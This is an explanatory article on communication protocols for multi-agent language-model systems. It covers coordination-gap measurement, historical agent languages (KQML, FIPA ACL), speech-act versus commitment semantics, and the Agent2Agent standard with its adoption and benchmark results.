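# Structured communication protocols and coordination among AI agents

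## What a coordination gap is and what a message protocol can supply

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its own actions as it pursues a task. Developers now often run several agents on one job, sometimes because the job is large and sometimes because different people have each instructed their own agent. Agents that exchange messages and act with no human taking part form an AI-only network.

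A message protocol is a set of agreed rules for what form a message takes, who may send one and when, and what must follow. Agent2Agent, the current standard for messages between agents, is one example. Much of the interest in protocols comes from the finding that several agents often do worse than a single agent that has the whole job. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) found that in coding tasks the loss can reach about half of what one agent achieves.

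### How a message reaches an agent

A language model continues text. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), everything it does depends on its context window, the text in front of it at that moment. The rest of the agent is the *harness*, the ordinary software around the model that runs its actions and returns the results. As defined in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also controls what the model sees, which tools it may call and when it stops.

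*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one cycle of such a harness. The harness assembles the conversation so far and sends it to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to read a file. If it returns a request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation, checks whether the conversation has grown too long, and starts again.

Messages from other agents come in the same way, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists routing them among the harness's jobs. In CooperBench, an agent sends a message by calling a tool, and the harness includes that message in the recipient's next prompt. In *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each message begins with the label "[other agent]:". *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026)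 tests several channels, including a shared file to which both agents append lines. The recipient sees a new message in the file only when it opens the file again.

Either way, the model reads the message as more text alongside its instructions, the code and the tool results, and may act on it or ignore it. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that an agent can receive a teammate's note about how two pieces of code should fit together and then write code that contradicts it, with nothing in the channel to prevent this.

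### Measuring the gap

The *coordination gap* is the success rate of one agent doing whole tasks minus the success rate of several agents dividing the same tasks. In a hypothetical set of 100 two-part tasks, one agent working on both parts completes 70, while two copies of the same model, with one part each, complete 45. The gap is 25 percentage points, or about 36% of the single agent's success rate.

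A weaker model that completes 12 tasks alone and 8 as a pair has a gap of only four tasks but has lost a third of its successes. Sun and colleagues therefore report both the difference and the ratio. They use only tasks that a single agent can usually solve with all the facts, and they split the facts so that neither half is enough. Without the first condition, the difference would include failures to solve the problem as well as failures to coordinate.

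The gap can be negative. In *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), teams of 3 to 20 agents gathered, crafted and fought in an online role-playing game. Teams running on Gemini 3 Flash completed 52.0% of the tasks, while a single agent with everyone's roles and items completed 28.6%. Part of the advantage is probably that a team can take more actions, since each agent takes one action per round and the number of rounds is limited.

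In some settings, the single agent is only a baseline for comparison. Mediratta and colleagues study programmers who each instruct their own agent without knowing about the others. One agent could do all the work there only if somebody first collected everyone's requests.

### Three things a team can lack

Suppose two friends, Ana and Ben, plan to catch a train together. Their trip can fail in three quite different ways.

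- **Information.** Ana has seen a notice that the train leaves twenty minutes early, and Ben has not. Ana has the fact Ben needs.
- **A shared convention.** The station has a north and a south entrance. Either would do for a meeting point, but only if both friends pick the same one. No fact about the station would tell them which.
- **Follow-through.** Ben agrees to buy both tickets, so Ana doesn't buy one, and Ben turns up without them. Or Ben does buy them, and Ana, who knew the plan, queues for a ticket anyway and misses the train.

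A team of agents can have all the facts it needs and still fail because it lacks a shared convention. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested this with 51 small programming tasks. Two agents each wrote half the methods of one class (a bundle of data and the functions that work on it) without being able to communicate. One was told to store data as lists, the other as dictionaries, which look items up by a key. Each half might be sound, but the two would not work together. Surveys of the field tend to stress information instead. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents communication largely as a remedy for each agent's partial view of its surroundings.

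With full written specifications, a single agent passed 89% of the tests and the pair passed 58%. With only the names and inputs of the functions, the single agent passed 56% and the pair 25%. Better documentation helped both, but the gap stayed at around 30 points. In a further experiment, Chacón Sartori separated the two causes and attributed 16 points to the difficulty of writing compatible code without shared decisions and 11 to hidden information. These figures shouldn't be generalized far, because the experiment deliberately included a clash between lists and dictionaries. They do support treating the absence of shared decisions and hidden information as separate problems.

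Follow-through covers failures on both sides of an agreement. Khatua and colleagues call it a *commitment* failure when an agent does not do what it promised, and an *expectation* failure when an agent ignores a plan its partner has clearly announced. In both cases the agents have already exchanged the necessary information, so sending more messages is unlikely to help.

The boundaries blur a little. Once Ana has picked the north entrance, her choice is a fact that Ben lacks and a message can give him, but someone still has to make that choice.

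### Four layers of a protocol

People use "protocol" for rules of several kinds, and the kinds supply different things. It helps to pull four layers apart.

| Layer | What its rules settle | For Ana and Ben | What it could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Who can reach whom, and when a message enters the recipient's text | Ben's phone is on | Information |
| Message format | What a message must contain | Every plan names a time and an entrance | Information, and a convention if the choice has its own field |
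| Order of exchange | Who speaks first, and who must answer before anyone acts | Ana proposes, Ben confirms, then both set out | A convention, and information if one side must ask first |
| Enforcement | What happens when someone departs from an agreement | The booking stays open until Ben has paid | Follow-through |

Delivery is a precondition for anything the agents settle by message. On its own it supplies only what a sender thinks to send.

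Format matters because a well-structured message can still omit the information the recipient needs. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) describe two agents checking an order. One knows which connector type the customer asked for, the other knows which type arrived, and each type is equally likely to be either of two. A probability fits easily into a structured field, but both agents will estimate a 50% chance of a match whatever they saw, so they learn nothing by exchanging estimates. They can settle the question by exchanging the types. Chu and Shen define the *reporting loss* as the lowest expected prediction error achievable from the reports, minus the lowest achievable from all the evidence. Here it equals log 2, or one bit, which is all the information there was to learn about whether the connectors match. In a larger version with 60 test cases, combining the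 agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the specifications gave 60.

The order in which agents exchange messages is the layer that most directly produces a convention. The survey *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes systems in which agents speak one by one from systems in which they speak simultaneously. If Ana and Ben text at the same moment, one may write "north" and the other "south", and they still haven't agreed. If Ana writes first, Ben can agree to her choice.

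The order of messages can also prevent information loss. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of yes-or-no entries and another agent the code of the single entry that mattered, and allowed only 64 tokens (word fragments) of messages. The team answered 74 of 100 cases correctly when the table holder had to send entries without knowing the code, and all 100 when the other agent sent the code first.

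Enforcement is the only one of the four that acts after the agents have finished communicating. In the system that Xue and colleagues built, agents record an interface contract, a written agreement on the names, inputs and outputs that two pieces of code will use to connect. The harness compares the finished code with the contract and rejects the code if the two provably differ. This check covers only what the agents wrote down and what software can verify, so code can match its contract exactly and still do the wrong thing.

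### Experiments that change the channel

Experiments are needed to determine which layer would help a given team. The usual one is a *communication ablation*, which removes or alters the message channel and keeps everything else fixed to measure what the channel contributes.

In AgentWorld, success fell from 52.0% to 22.9% when agents could not chat. When the silent agents were also given a shared plan written by humans, which is roughly a convention without a way to send messages, success was 17.6%. Shu and colleagues suggest that agents who cannot talk cannot repair a plan once its assumptions fail. The five-point difference between the two silent conditions is too small to show that the plan did harm, but the plan was clearly no substitute for talking.

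If performance drops when the channel is removed, the agents were getting something from it. If performance doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because the channel may have been useless, the agents may have used it badly, or they may have had another source for the same facts. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026) illustrates the last possibility. Removing messages made little difference when agents could see everything their collaborators did, and mattered more when they could see only part of it, though the experiment was small, with six runs per configuration. The result also depends on which score is used. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), removing communication cut the coordination score more than removing memory or reasoning did, but general progress in the environment changed little, from 13.8% to 11.6% for one model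 and from 7.3% to 8.3% for the other.

Another kind of ablation varies the number of rounds. If success rises with more rounds, the agents may be benefiting from each other's messages or only from the extra computation. If success falls, the messages may still have carried useful information. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) explains why with a simple model. Let *p* be the share of agents with the right answer, *a* the chance that a round of discussion corrects a wrong agent, and *b* the chance that it misleads a right one. One round then changes *p* by (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*, which is negative whenever *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the threshold is 75%, so discussion makes a group that starts at 80% less accurate, even though it is three times as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a right one. The model assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same however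 many agents are right, which is unlikely in real groups.

Varying the message format while keeping the channel open can show whether a format loses essential information, but the results also depend on how much work each format leaves to the reader. Chu and Shen compressed their lookup table into a compact code. For tables of up to 64 entries, the whole table then fitted into one message, so asking first no longer had an advantage. With 1,024 entries and a larger message allowance, the table still fitted, but the receiving model answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when it had eight times as much room to reason.

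Finally, experimenters can give agents the missing information directly, which is called an *oracle condition*. If a single agent receives all the information and still fails, the task is too hard for the model, and the failure is not due to coordination. A more targeted version keeps two agents and gives each the other's instructions word for word. If they still do worse than the single agent, missing instructions cannot fully explain the gap, and problems with conventions or follow-through may also contribute.

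Oracles often change more than the information agents have, though. Mediratta and colleagues' oracle also tells both agents to solve the two problems together, which changes their goals. In AgentWorld, the "oracle" is one agent that sees all messages and directs the team. It raised success from 52.0% to 60.0%, but the improvement could come from its wider view or from its directing the team.

### Keeping the comparison fair

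All of these experiments depend on holding the model, the tasks and the budget fixed. A different model may be better at the work, and a different set of tasks may be easier. Of the three, researchers most often fail to hold the budget fixed, because several agents talking for several rounds make many more model calls than one agent answering once.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat one answer from a single model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the single model could answer several times and combine the answers, for instance by majority vote. In one of the studies, a debate among five agents averaged 71.5% accuracy, which beat a single answer (67.0%) but not a plain vote over five answers (74.7%). *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports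 that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that take several steps to answer when both were allowed the same amount of reasoning text.

These results apply mostly to tasks where every agent sees the same question, so messages can add computation but not information. When the facts are divided among agents, an agent cannot make up for a missing fact by answering repeatedly. Budgets still matter for measuring the gap, and Sun and colleagues let their single agent revise its answer once to offset the extra passes that a pair gets from conversation.

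Random variation also makes coordination gains hard to measure. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) began as a comparison of two coordination channels with no channel, and found no detectable effect. It then examined how much scores drift between protocols that give the model equivalent inputs, and argues that this drift could overturn the interpretation of much recent work. Small gains from a single run are weak evidence, and the obvious remedy is to repeat runs on the same tasks.

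Xue and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of message format. Their two main teams share the model, the plan, the division of work, the tools and the number of workers, and differ only in how they coordinate. One team uses free-form messages, and the other uses structured records that the harness checks. The harness also shows workers a recorded finding when they open the code it concerns. Any difference in test scores between the two teams therefore reflects the combined effect of message format, enforcement and the timing of delivery.

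## The first agent languages: KQML and FIPA ACL

The first attempts at a common language for agents date from the early 1990s, when agents were hand-written programs that could not read English. To make two of them work together, a programmer had to write code for that pair. Ten programs make 45 pairs, so a shared language could save a lot of work.

A consortium supported by ARPA, the US military research agency, developed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). In *An Overview of KQML*, Finin, McKay and Fritzson (1992) envisioned uses such as transport planning, with separate programs for planning and scheduling. In 1996, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) began work on a more formal language. FIPA was a non-profit association of companies and universities, with 56 members by 2002. Its Agent Communication Language, FIPA ACL, became a standard in December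 2002.

### Speech acts and performatives

Both languages are based on speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin introduced and John Searle refined. The theory starts from the observation that people do things by speaking, such as promising, ordering or warning. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theory separates the words themselves (the locution) from what the speaker means to do with them (the illocution) and from their effect on the listener (the perlocution).

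If Ana texts Ben "The train leaves at ten", she may be passing on a fact or telling him to hurry. Ben can work out which from the time and what he knows about Ana. A program in 1992 could not, so each KQML message starts with a label, called a *performative*, that identifies its illocution, the act the sender means to perform.

*KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) illustrates KQML messages with queries about the price of IBM shares. With the performative `ask-one`, the sender requests a single answer. With `ask-all` it requests every answer the recipient has, and with `subscribe` it requests a new message whenever the price changes. The software that carries the messages ignores their content, so agents can write the content in any formal language they share.

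KQML also let agents find each other through special agents called facilitators. For example, an agent that holds share prices sends the facilitator an `advertise` message. Another agent can then ask the facilitator to fetch a price and pass it on (`broker`), to forward the question so that the answer comes back directly (`recruit`), or to name a suitable agent (`recommend`).

KQML had about two dozen standard performatives, but groups could add their own and did not have to support every standard one. Dialects developed, and two agents that both used KQML could still fail to understand each other. FIPA responded with a library of 22 formally defined acts. The *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002) lets an agent omit any act except `not-understood`, but requires it to follow the definition of every act it uses.

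### A FIPA message, field by field

FIPA's *ACL Message Structure Specification* (2002) lists 13 fields. The table fills them in for a buyer who wants 50 boxes of plums, extending an example from FIPA's library.

| Field | In this message | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| performative | `cfp` | The kind of act, here a call for proposals |
| sender | buyer | Who is speaking |
| receiver | seller-1, seller-2, seller-3 | Who should act on the message |
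| reply-to | buyer-office | Where to send replies, if not to the sender |
| content | Sell 50 boxes of plums, at a price below 10 | What the act is about |
| language | `fipa-sl` | The formal language of the content |
| encoding | UTF-8 | How the content is stored as characters |
| ontology | `fruit-market` | The vocabulary that gives "plum" and "price" their meaning |
| protocol | `fipa-contract-net` | The sequence of messages this one belongs to |
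| conversation-id | buyer-017 | A unique label for the whole conversation |
| reply-with | call-1 | A label that replies must quote |
| in-reply-to | (empty) | The label of the message this one answers |
| reply-by | 12:00 | The deadline for a reply |

In FIPA's formal language, the content has two parts. One is the action, `(sell plum 50)`, and the other is a request for any *x* such that the price of plums is *x* and *x* is less than 10. A seller answers with a `propose` message that repeats the action and gives *x* a value, such as 5.

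Only the performative is required. Senders may omit a field whose value is clear from context, but FIPA warns that agents that do so may not be able to work together. The last five fields control the conversation. They let a seller in several negotiations tell which one a message belongs to, and let the buyer know when to stop waiting. FIPA advises developers to send messages only within a set protocol, and calls doing without one "an extremely ambitious undertaking".

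### The contract net

The protocol that the buyer's message names, the contract net, is a procedure for handing out tasks that Smith and Davis originally developed. FIPA (2002), in the *Contract Net Interaction Protocol Specification*, gives it four steps:

1. A manager sends several agents a call for proposals, with the task, any conditions and a deadline.
2. Each agent either sends a proposal, stating its price or other terms, or refuses.
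3. After the deadline, the manager compares the proposals. It may accept one, several or none, and it rejects the rest, including any that came late.
4. An agent whose proposal the manager has accepted is committed to the task. It later reports that it has finished or that it has failed.

Suppose a manager has two parcels to send and three couriers, each with room for one parcel. Their costs are as follows.

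| Courier | Parcel 1 | Parcel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 12 |
| C | 9 | 10 |

The manager calls for proposals on parcel 1, and courier A wins with a bid of 4. The manager then calls for proposals on parcel 2. Courier A is full and refuses, B bids 12, and C wins with 10. The total is 14. If the manager had collected bids on both parcels before awarding either, it could have given parcel 1 to B and parcel 2 to A, for a total of 11.

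The protocol gives the manager the couriers' private costs and settles who does what, so it supplies both information and a convention. It doesn't guarantee a good allocation. It also depends on honest bids, because courier A could have asked 5 for parcel 1 and still won.

The protocol also does little to ensure that agents follow through. A courier that wins a parcel and then does nothing has broken its commitment, but the protocol includes no penalty, and FIPA explicitly leaves developers to handle interactions that end unexpectedly.

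### Meaning as belief and intention

FIPA wanted each act to mean the same thing to every agent. FIPA therefore defined an act by the conditions under which an agent may perform it, called *feasibility preconditions*, and by the result the agent is aiming for, called the *rational effect*. For an `inform` message from agent *i* to agent *j* with the statement φ, these are:

- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
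- Effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that the sender, *i*, believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that the receiver, *j*, believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that *j* leans one way without being sure. The sender must believe φ and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it. The sender aims to make the receiver believe φ. The receiver may conclude that the sender believes φ, but whether the receiver also believes φ depends on how much it trusts the sender.

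FIPA built the other acts from four basic ones: `inform`, `request`, `confirm` (for a receiver who is unsure) and `disconfirm` (for one who is probably mistaken). For instance, a `propose` is an `inform` that the sender will intend to do a task once the receiver intends the sender to do it and the conditions hold. By this definition, an accepted bid leaves the bidder with an intention to do the task. The contract net specification goes further and gives the bidder a commitment, which is an obligation to the manager.

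The definitions draw heavily on ARCOL, a language France Télécom had developed. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* proposed ARCOL as part of a system with its own theory of communication and cooperation. The standard kept an assumption of cooperation, and its definitions require the sender to be sincere. In a footnote, FIPA acknowledges that an agent might have reasons not to be, such as protecting confidential information, but leaves those cases out of scope.

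### The objection, and meaning as public commitment

Suppose a seller informs a buyer that it has 50 boxes of plums when it has only 30. The seller followed FIPA's definition if it miscounted, because it believed what it said, but not if it lied. The message is the same in both cases, so neither the buyer nor an auditor can tell from it whether the seller complied.

Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, argued that such definitions are unsuitable for most systems of independent agents, because different people build the agents in different ways and there is no uniform method for determining what each agent believes or intends. FIPA acknowledged that it had not solved the problem of testing whether an agent conforms. Its definition of `inform` also excludes some ordinary messages, such as when an agent closes a negotiation by saying "so the price is $5",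 which both sides already know.

Critics proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013) describes a commitment as a relation in which a debtor owes a creditor some result if some condition holds. A merchant's offer, for example, commits the merchant to deliver the goods if the customer pays. If the customer pays but the goods don't arrive by the agreed date, anyone with the records can see that the merchant broke the commitment, without knowing whether the merchant intended to keep it.

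An `inform` can likewise count as a public commitment to the truth of a statement, so the seller with 30 boxes is at fault either way. *Communication languages for multiagent systems* redefines an existing library of acts using the agents' social state instead of their mental states.

In the 2013 paper, all nine researchers agreed that open systems need social definitions and that FIPA's were unsuitable for such systems, but they differed on whether commitments are enough. Jones and Artikis thought commitments alone were insufficient, and Chopra described a practical problem with messages that cross. If a merchant withdraws an offer while the customer's payment is on its way, the customer may infer that the merchant is committed, while the merchant may infer that it isn't. Public definitions therefore still need rules for deciding whose record counts.

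FIPA's approach has reasonable arguments in its favor, too. FIPA pointed out that its mental terms do not dictate how anyone builds an agent, since an "intention" can be implicit in the code of a simple program. The definitions also help an agent choose what to send. For example, an agent that wants to know whether it is raining can look for an act whose intended effect is finding out. A commitment specifies what a message binds the sender to, but doesn't by itself give a reason for sending it.

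Huget and Wooldridge (2004) showed how to apply model checking, an automatic method of verifying that a program with finitely many states meets a specification. They used a programming language in which agents have explicit beliefs and intentions. This answers the objection about checking for a company that is testing its own agents, but it doesn't help a buyer who cannot see the program of a stranger's agent.

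### A shared vocabulary

Two agents that agree on what `inform` means may still disagree on what "price" means. In FIPA's plum example, the content of the seller's proposal gives the price of plums as 5 but doesn't specify whether that is for one box or all 50.

The *ontology*, a set of definitions for the terms of a subject, has to settle this. The message only names the ontology, so somebody has to write it, and every programmer has to build agents that follow it. Finin and colleagues expected many ontologies, and the consortium behind KQML had a separate working group for them. Another group developed a common language for content, the Knowledge Interchange Format, though some researchers thought it was too early to standardize on any such language.

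A FIPA agent that receives a message with an unfamiliar ontology can reply `not-understood`. This doesn't help when both agents recognize the ontology but their programmers interpreted a term differently. If the buyer's programmer took "price" to mean the price of the whole order and the seller's took it to mean the price of one box, every message would still be valid. The agents would close a deal in which the buyer expects to pay $5 and the seller expects to receive $250.

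### What developers adopted

Researchers used KQML mainly in prototypes. In one, Finin and colleagues connected existing military transport programs, including a planner and a scheduler, that had not been designed to work together.

The best-known software for FIPA's language is JADE, a toolkit for building agents in Java. According to its documentation, its message class complies with FIPA's message structure. An add-on for JADE introduced some checks based on FIPA's definitions of meaning, such as blocking an `inform` whose content is an action instead of a statement. According to the add-on's programmer's guide, the main platform did not explicitly take those definitions into account. Developers could therefore use FIPA's format and ignore its theory of beliefs and intentions, which suggests that the format was more useful.

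Broad commercial support did not follow. Chopra and colleagues, who worked in the field, called the impact of its advances "somewhat muted", and Bădică and colleagues describe FIPA's standards as a failed attempt at standardization. They blame the rigidity of agent languages in general. All agents had to share a predefined ontology and follow a strict protocol, they say, and coped poorly with anything new.

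Weak requirements probably hurt FIPA ACL as well. FIPA did not require even its own members to use its standards, and an agent could comply while supporting almost none of the communicative acts. A company that adopted the language therefore had little assurance that another company's agent would understand it. It is hard to say which of these problems mattered most. By 2013 Singh had concluded that researchers should stop looking for a general-purpose agent language, because the meaning of a message depends on its context and each community of users will need its own standards.

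### What language models change

An agent built on a language model can write "Find out how much item 66A costs!", as in an example from Bădică and colleagues, and the recipient will recognize the request without a performative. The agents need no predefined ontology and can ask each other about unclear terms. But they are less predictable, because the same message can produce different responses. Free-form text also gives attackers more places to hide malicious instructions and may cost more to process at scale.

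The largest gain is in vocabulary. A language model can recognize that "price" might refer to a box or to the whole order, and it can ask which is meant. But it has to notice the ambiguity first, and agents that know what the words mean still have to make shared decisions, such as the choice between lists and dictionaries in Chacón Sartori's experiment. An agent can also understand a promise without keeping it, as the broken promises between coding agents in CooperBench show.

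Bădică and colleagues also discuss Agora, a proposed protocol that lets agents choose between natural language and more formal exchanges to suit the situation. They think it is at a very early stage and, given FIPA's history, doubt that such proposals will be widely accepted.

Language models make FIPA's definitions even harder to apply. Researchers still dispute whether a model has beliefs, and its knowledge is spread over billions of weights instead of explicit statements that an auditor could read. Definitions based on commitments avoid this problem because they depend on messages and later events, but they need a clear record of who committed to what. If an agent writes "I'll probably handle the tests", someone has to decide whether that was a commitment. In FIPA's language, the sender would have made this explicit with a performative such as `agree`.

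## Agent2Agent, the current standard for messages between agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets one AI agent find another, give it a task and collect the result. Google launched it in April 2025 to solve much the same problem that KQML's designers faced in the 1990s, which was that every pair of agents needed its own connecting code. Unlike FIPA's language, A2A quickly won the support of the largest software companies.

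The first stable version of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, 1.0, came out in March 2026. It lets agents work together while remaining *opaque*, so neither has to reveal its memory, plans or tools. An agent knows only what the other agent sends and what that agent's owner has published about it.

### Cards, tasks, messages and artifacts

The agent that asks for work is the *client*, and the agent that does the work is the *server*. An agent can be both at once, since a server may pass part of its task to a third agent. According to Ghumare's (2026) developer guide, *A2A v1.0*, A2A standardizes four things, and the rest of the specification covers how to transport them.

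- An **Agent Card** is a file that describes an agent. It gives the agent's name, skills and web address, the formats it accepts, and how a client can log in.
- A **task** is a unit of work. It has an identifier, a current state and, in the end, results.
- A **message** is a single communication between client and server. It consists of one or more *parts*, each of which is text, a file, a link to a file or structured data.
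- An **artifact** is something the task produced, such as a report or a map. It also consists of parts.

A client can get a card by fetching `agent-card.json` from a fixed location on the server's web domain, by searching a registry of agents, or by using a card that a developer supplied in advance. The fixed location only helps a client that already knows the domain, so finding an unknown agent still depends on someone running a good registry.

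The owner may sign the card digitally. A valid signature shows that the card comes from the claimed provider and that nobody has altered it, but not that the agent performs the listed skills well.

Once work begins, the client follows it through the task's state. Version 1.0 has nine states, one of which is a technical placeholder. The other eight are these:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `submitted` | The server has acknowledged the task |
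| `working` | The server is working on it |
| `input required` | The server needs more information before it can continue |
| `authorization required` | The server needs permission, for instance before it deletes something |
| `completed` | The task ended successfully |
| `failed` | The task ended with an error |
| `canceled` | The task stopped before it was finished |
| `rejected` | The server decided not to do the task |

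The last four are final. A server must return an error if a client sends another message to a task that has reached one of them.

### One task from discovery to result

The specification includes a sample card for a route-planning agent. Suppose a company's AI travel agent needs a driving route for an employee and has never dealt with this route planner. The table shows a possible exchange, omitting most of the technical fields.

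| Step | What happens | Simplified content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The travel agent fetches the card | `skill`: route optimizer; `description`: finds the best driving route in current traffic; `output`: map data |
| 2 | The travel agent sends a message | `text`: Plan a route to San Francisco airport, avoiding tolls |
| 3 | The route agent opens a task and asks a question | `task`: 17; `context`: 5; `state`: input required; `text`: Where does the trip start? |
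| 4 | The travel agent answers | `task`: 17; `text`: Mountain View |
| 5 | The route agent starts work | `task`: 17; `state`: working |
| 6 | The route agent delivers the route | `task`: 17; `artifact`: a file of map data |
| 7 | The route agent closes the task | `task`: 17; `state`: completed |

By default, the travel agent's call waits until the task finishes or pauses. That is fine for a route but awkward for a twenty-minute research job. For longer work, the client can ask for an immediate reply and check the task from time to time, keep a connection open for live updates, or give the server an address for notifications.

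The route arrives as an artifact because messages are less dependable. A client that loses its connection may miss some status messages, and the specification forbids relying on messages to deliver critical information.

If the travel agent then needs a route that also avoids ferries, it cannot reopen task 17. According to *Life of a Task*, a page of A2A's documentation, such a refinement has to start a new task in the same context. The travel agent would send a message marked with context 5, and the route agent would open task 18. Anyone who later examines the records can see which request led to which route.

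A2A messages have no equivalent of FIPA's performative. The message in step 2 is a request and the one in step 4 is an answer, but both are text from the client, and the model that reads them has to infer which is which. Task states convey some of the information that performatives did; for example, `rejected` resembles FIPA's `refuse`.

### How A2A differs from the Model Context Protocol

Between steps 5 and 6, the route agent probably needs live traffic data. It might get the data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Under MCP, a tool comes with a structured description of what it does and what inputs it takes. The agent supplies the inputs and receives an output.

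A2A is for communicating with another agent, which may ask a question, take hours or decline the job. A2A and MCP work together, and the travel agent in the example would never see the route agent's MCP calls. Developers have some choice about whether to build something as an agent or a tool. A route planner that only takes a start and a destination and returns a route could just as well be a tool.

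### Supporters and actual use

In June 2025, Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Two months later, IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol (ACP, not to be confused with FIPA's ACL) merged into A2A. On August 17, 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) that having both standards in the same foundation could make it easier for companies to switch between AI providers.

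A2A's promoters usually cite the organizations that support it. In *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), the Linux Foundation reported that their number had grown from more than 50 to more than 150 in a year. They include Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP. A2A's main repository on the code-sharing site GitHub had over 22,000 stars in April 2026 and about 25,000 by late August. But an organization can support a standard without using it, and a star is mainly a bookmark. The Agentic AI Foundation had 247 members in August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), but this is even weaker evidence of A2A's use because the foundation has several projects.

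There is better evidence that companies have built A2A into their products. Google, Microsoft and Amazon support it on their cloud platforms, and Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation uses A2A's fields to define tasks in one product. Outside cloud platforms, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei has adopted A2A as the standard between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps. It also reports that the messaging app WeChat is connecting to phone assistants in the same way, so that users can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call.

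None of these announcements gives the number of tasks that agents delegate through A2A, or how often the two agents belong to different companies. pkg.go.dev's *a2a* page (2026), in a public directory of software written in the programming language Go, listed only 15 other packages that import the core A2A package, far fewer than the 25,000 stars. That count is a weak measure of total use because it leaves out companies' private code and every other programming language.

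Two agents that both support A2A may also fail to connect, because version 1.0 changed the message format. An agent that offers only version 1.0 will reject a client that uses the earlier 0.3. Servers can offer both, but the software development kits were not all updated at once. According to the second part of Ghumare's guide, the JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 in July 2026, four months after the specification. KQML's dialects caused a similar problem, but A2A agents declare their versions and return a clear error.

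### Does the choice of protocol matter?

Du, Su and colleagues (2025) compared A2A with three other recent protocols, ACP, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora, in *ProtocolBench*. They kept each team's model, prompts and division of work the same and swapped only the protocol software that connected the agents. They left each protocol's own way of retrying and reconnecting in place, since a developer who chooses the protocol gets that too.

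| Scenario | What the agents do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Document questions | A planner and several specialists answer questions from the GAIA benchmark | A2A averaged 9.29 successful tasks, and the next-best protocol 7.28 |
| Streaming queue | A coordinator distributes 1,000 requests among four workers | The average delay ranged from 9.66 seconds with ACP to 13.14 with Agora |
| Failure recovery | Eight agents search for answers while three of them crash every two minutes and later rejoin | After a crash, teams kept 98.9% of their earlier answer rate with A2A, 92.4% with ACP, 87.0% with ANP and 81.3% with Agora |
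| Medical questions | Two doctor agents answer patients' questions while the testers attack the connections | Some protocols protected privacy better than others |

The differences are large enough to matter in practice. In the queue test, the job took 40 minutes with the fastest protocol and 55 with the slowest. No protocol was best at everything, so Du and colleagues built a router that picks one for each part of a system based on that part's requirements. The router cut recovery time after a crash from 8.00 seconds, the best result for any single protocol, to 6.55. It raised the number of successful document tasks only slightly, from 9.29 to 9.90.

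The recovery figures measure continuity, not answer quality. Even before any crash, the A2A team found answers to only about 15% of its queries. The gap in the document test is harder to explain, because the agents had the same instructions and followed the same pattern of messages. Lost or late messages, or chance, could account for some of it.

The results were also first published before version 1.0 of A2A, and newer software may behave differently. ProtocolBench mostly tests delivery, the bottom layer of a protocol. It fixes the agents' roles in advance and gives every protocol the same content to carry, so it can't show whether A2A helps agents understand a task or agree on a plan.

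### What A2A leaves open

A2A has no rule for deciding what a task description means. When the travel agent asked for a route "avoiding tolls", the route agent might have read this as a ban on toll roads or as a preference for free ones, and the two readings could produce routes that differ by an hour. The skills on an Agent Card are also described in ordinary language. A client can ask for the result in named fields, as in the specification's example of a request for a list of support tickets with a number and a description for each. This sets the format of the answer, but a field called `duration` could still give the driving time with or without traffic.

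The `input required` state gives the server a standard way to ask what the client meant, but the server first has to detect that the request is ambiguous.

**Conflicting plans.** Suppose the travel agent also asks a hotel agent for a room. The route agent plans an arrival on Monday night, but the hotel agent books a room from Tuesday. Both tasks end as `completed`. The route and hotel agents have never exchanged a message, so the travel agent will find the conflict only if it compares their results.

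One agent could contact the other as a client, but A2A has no set procedure for proposing a change, making a counterproposal and recording what they agreed. They would have to negotiate in free text. FIPA's contract net prescribed such a procedure, at least for awarding tasks.

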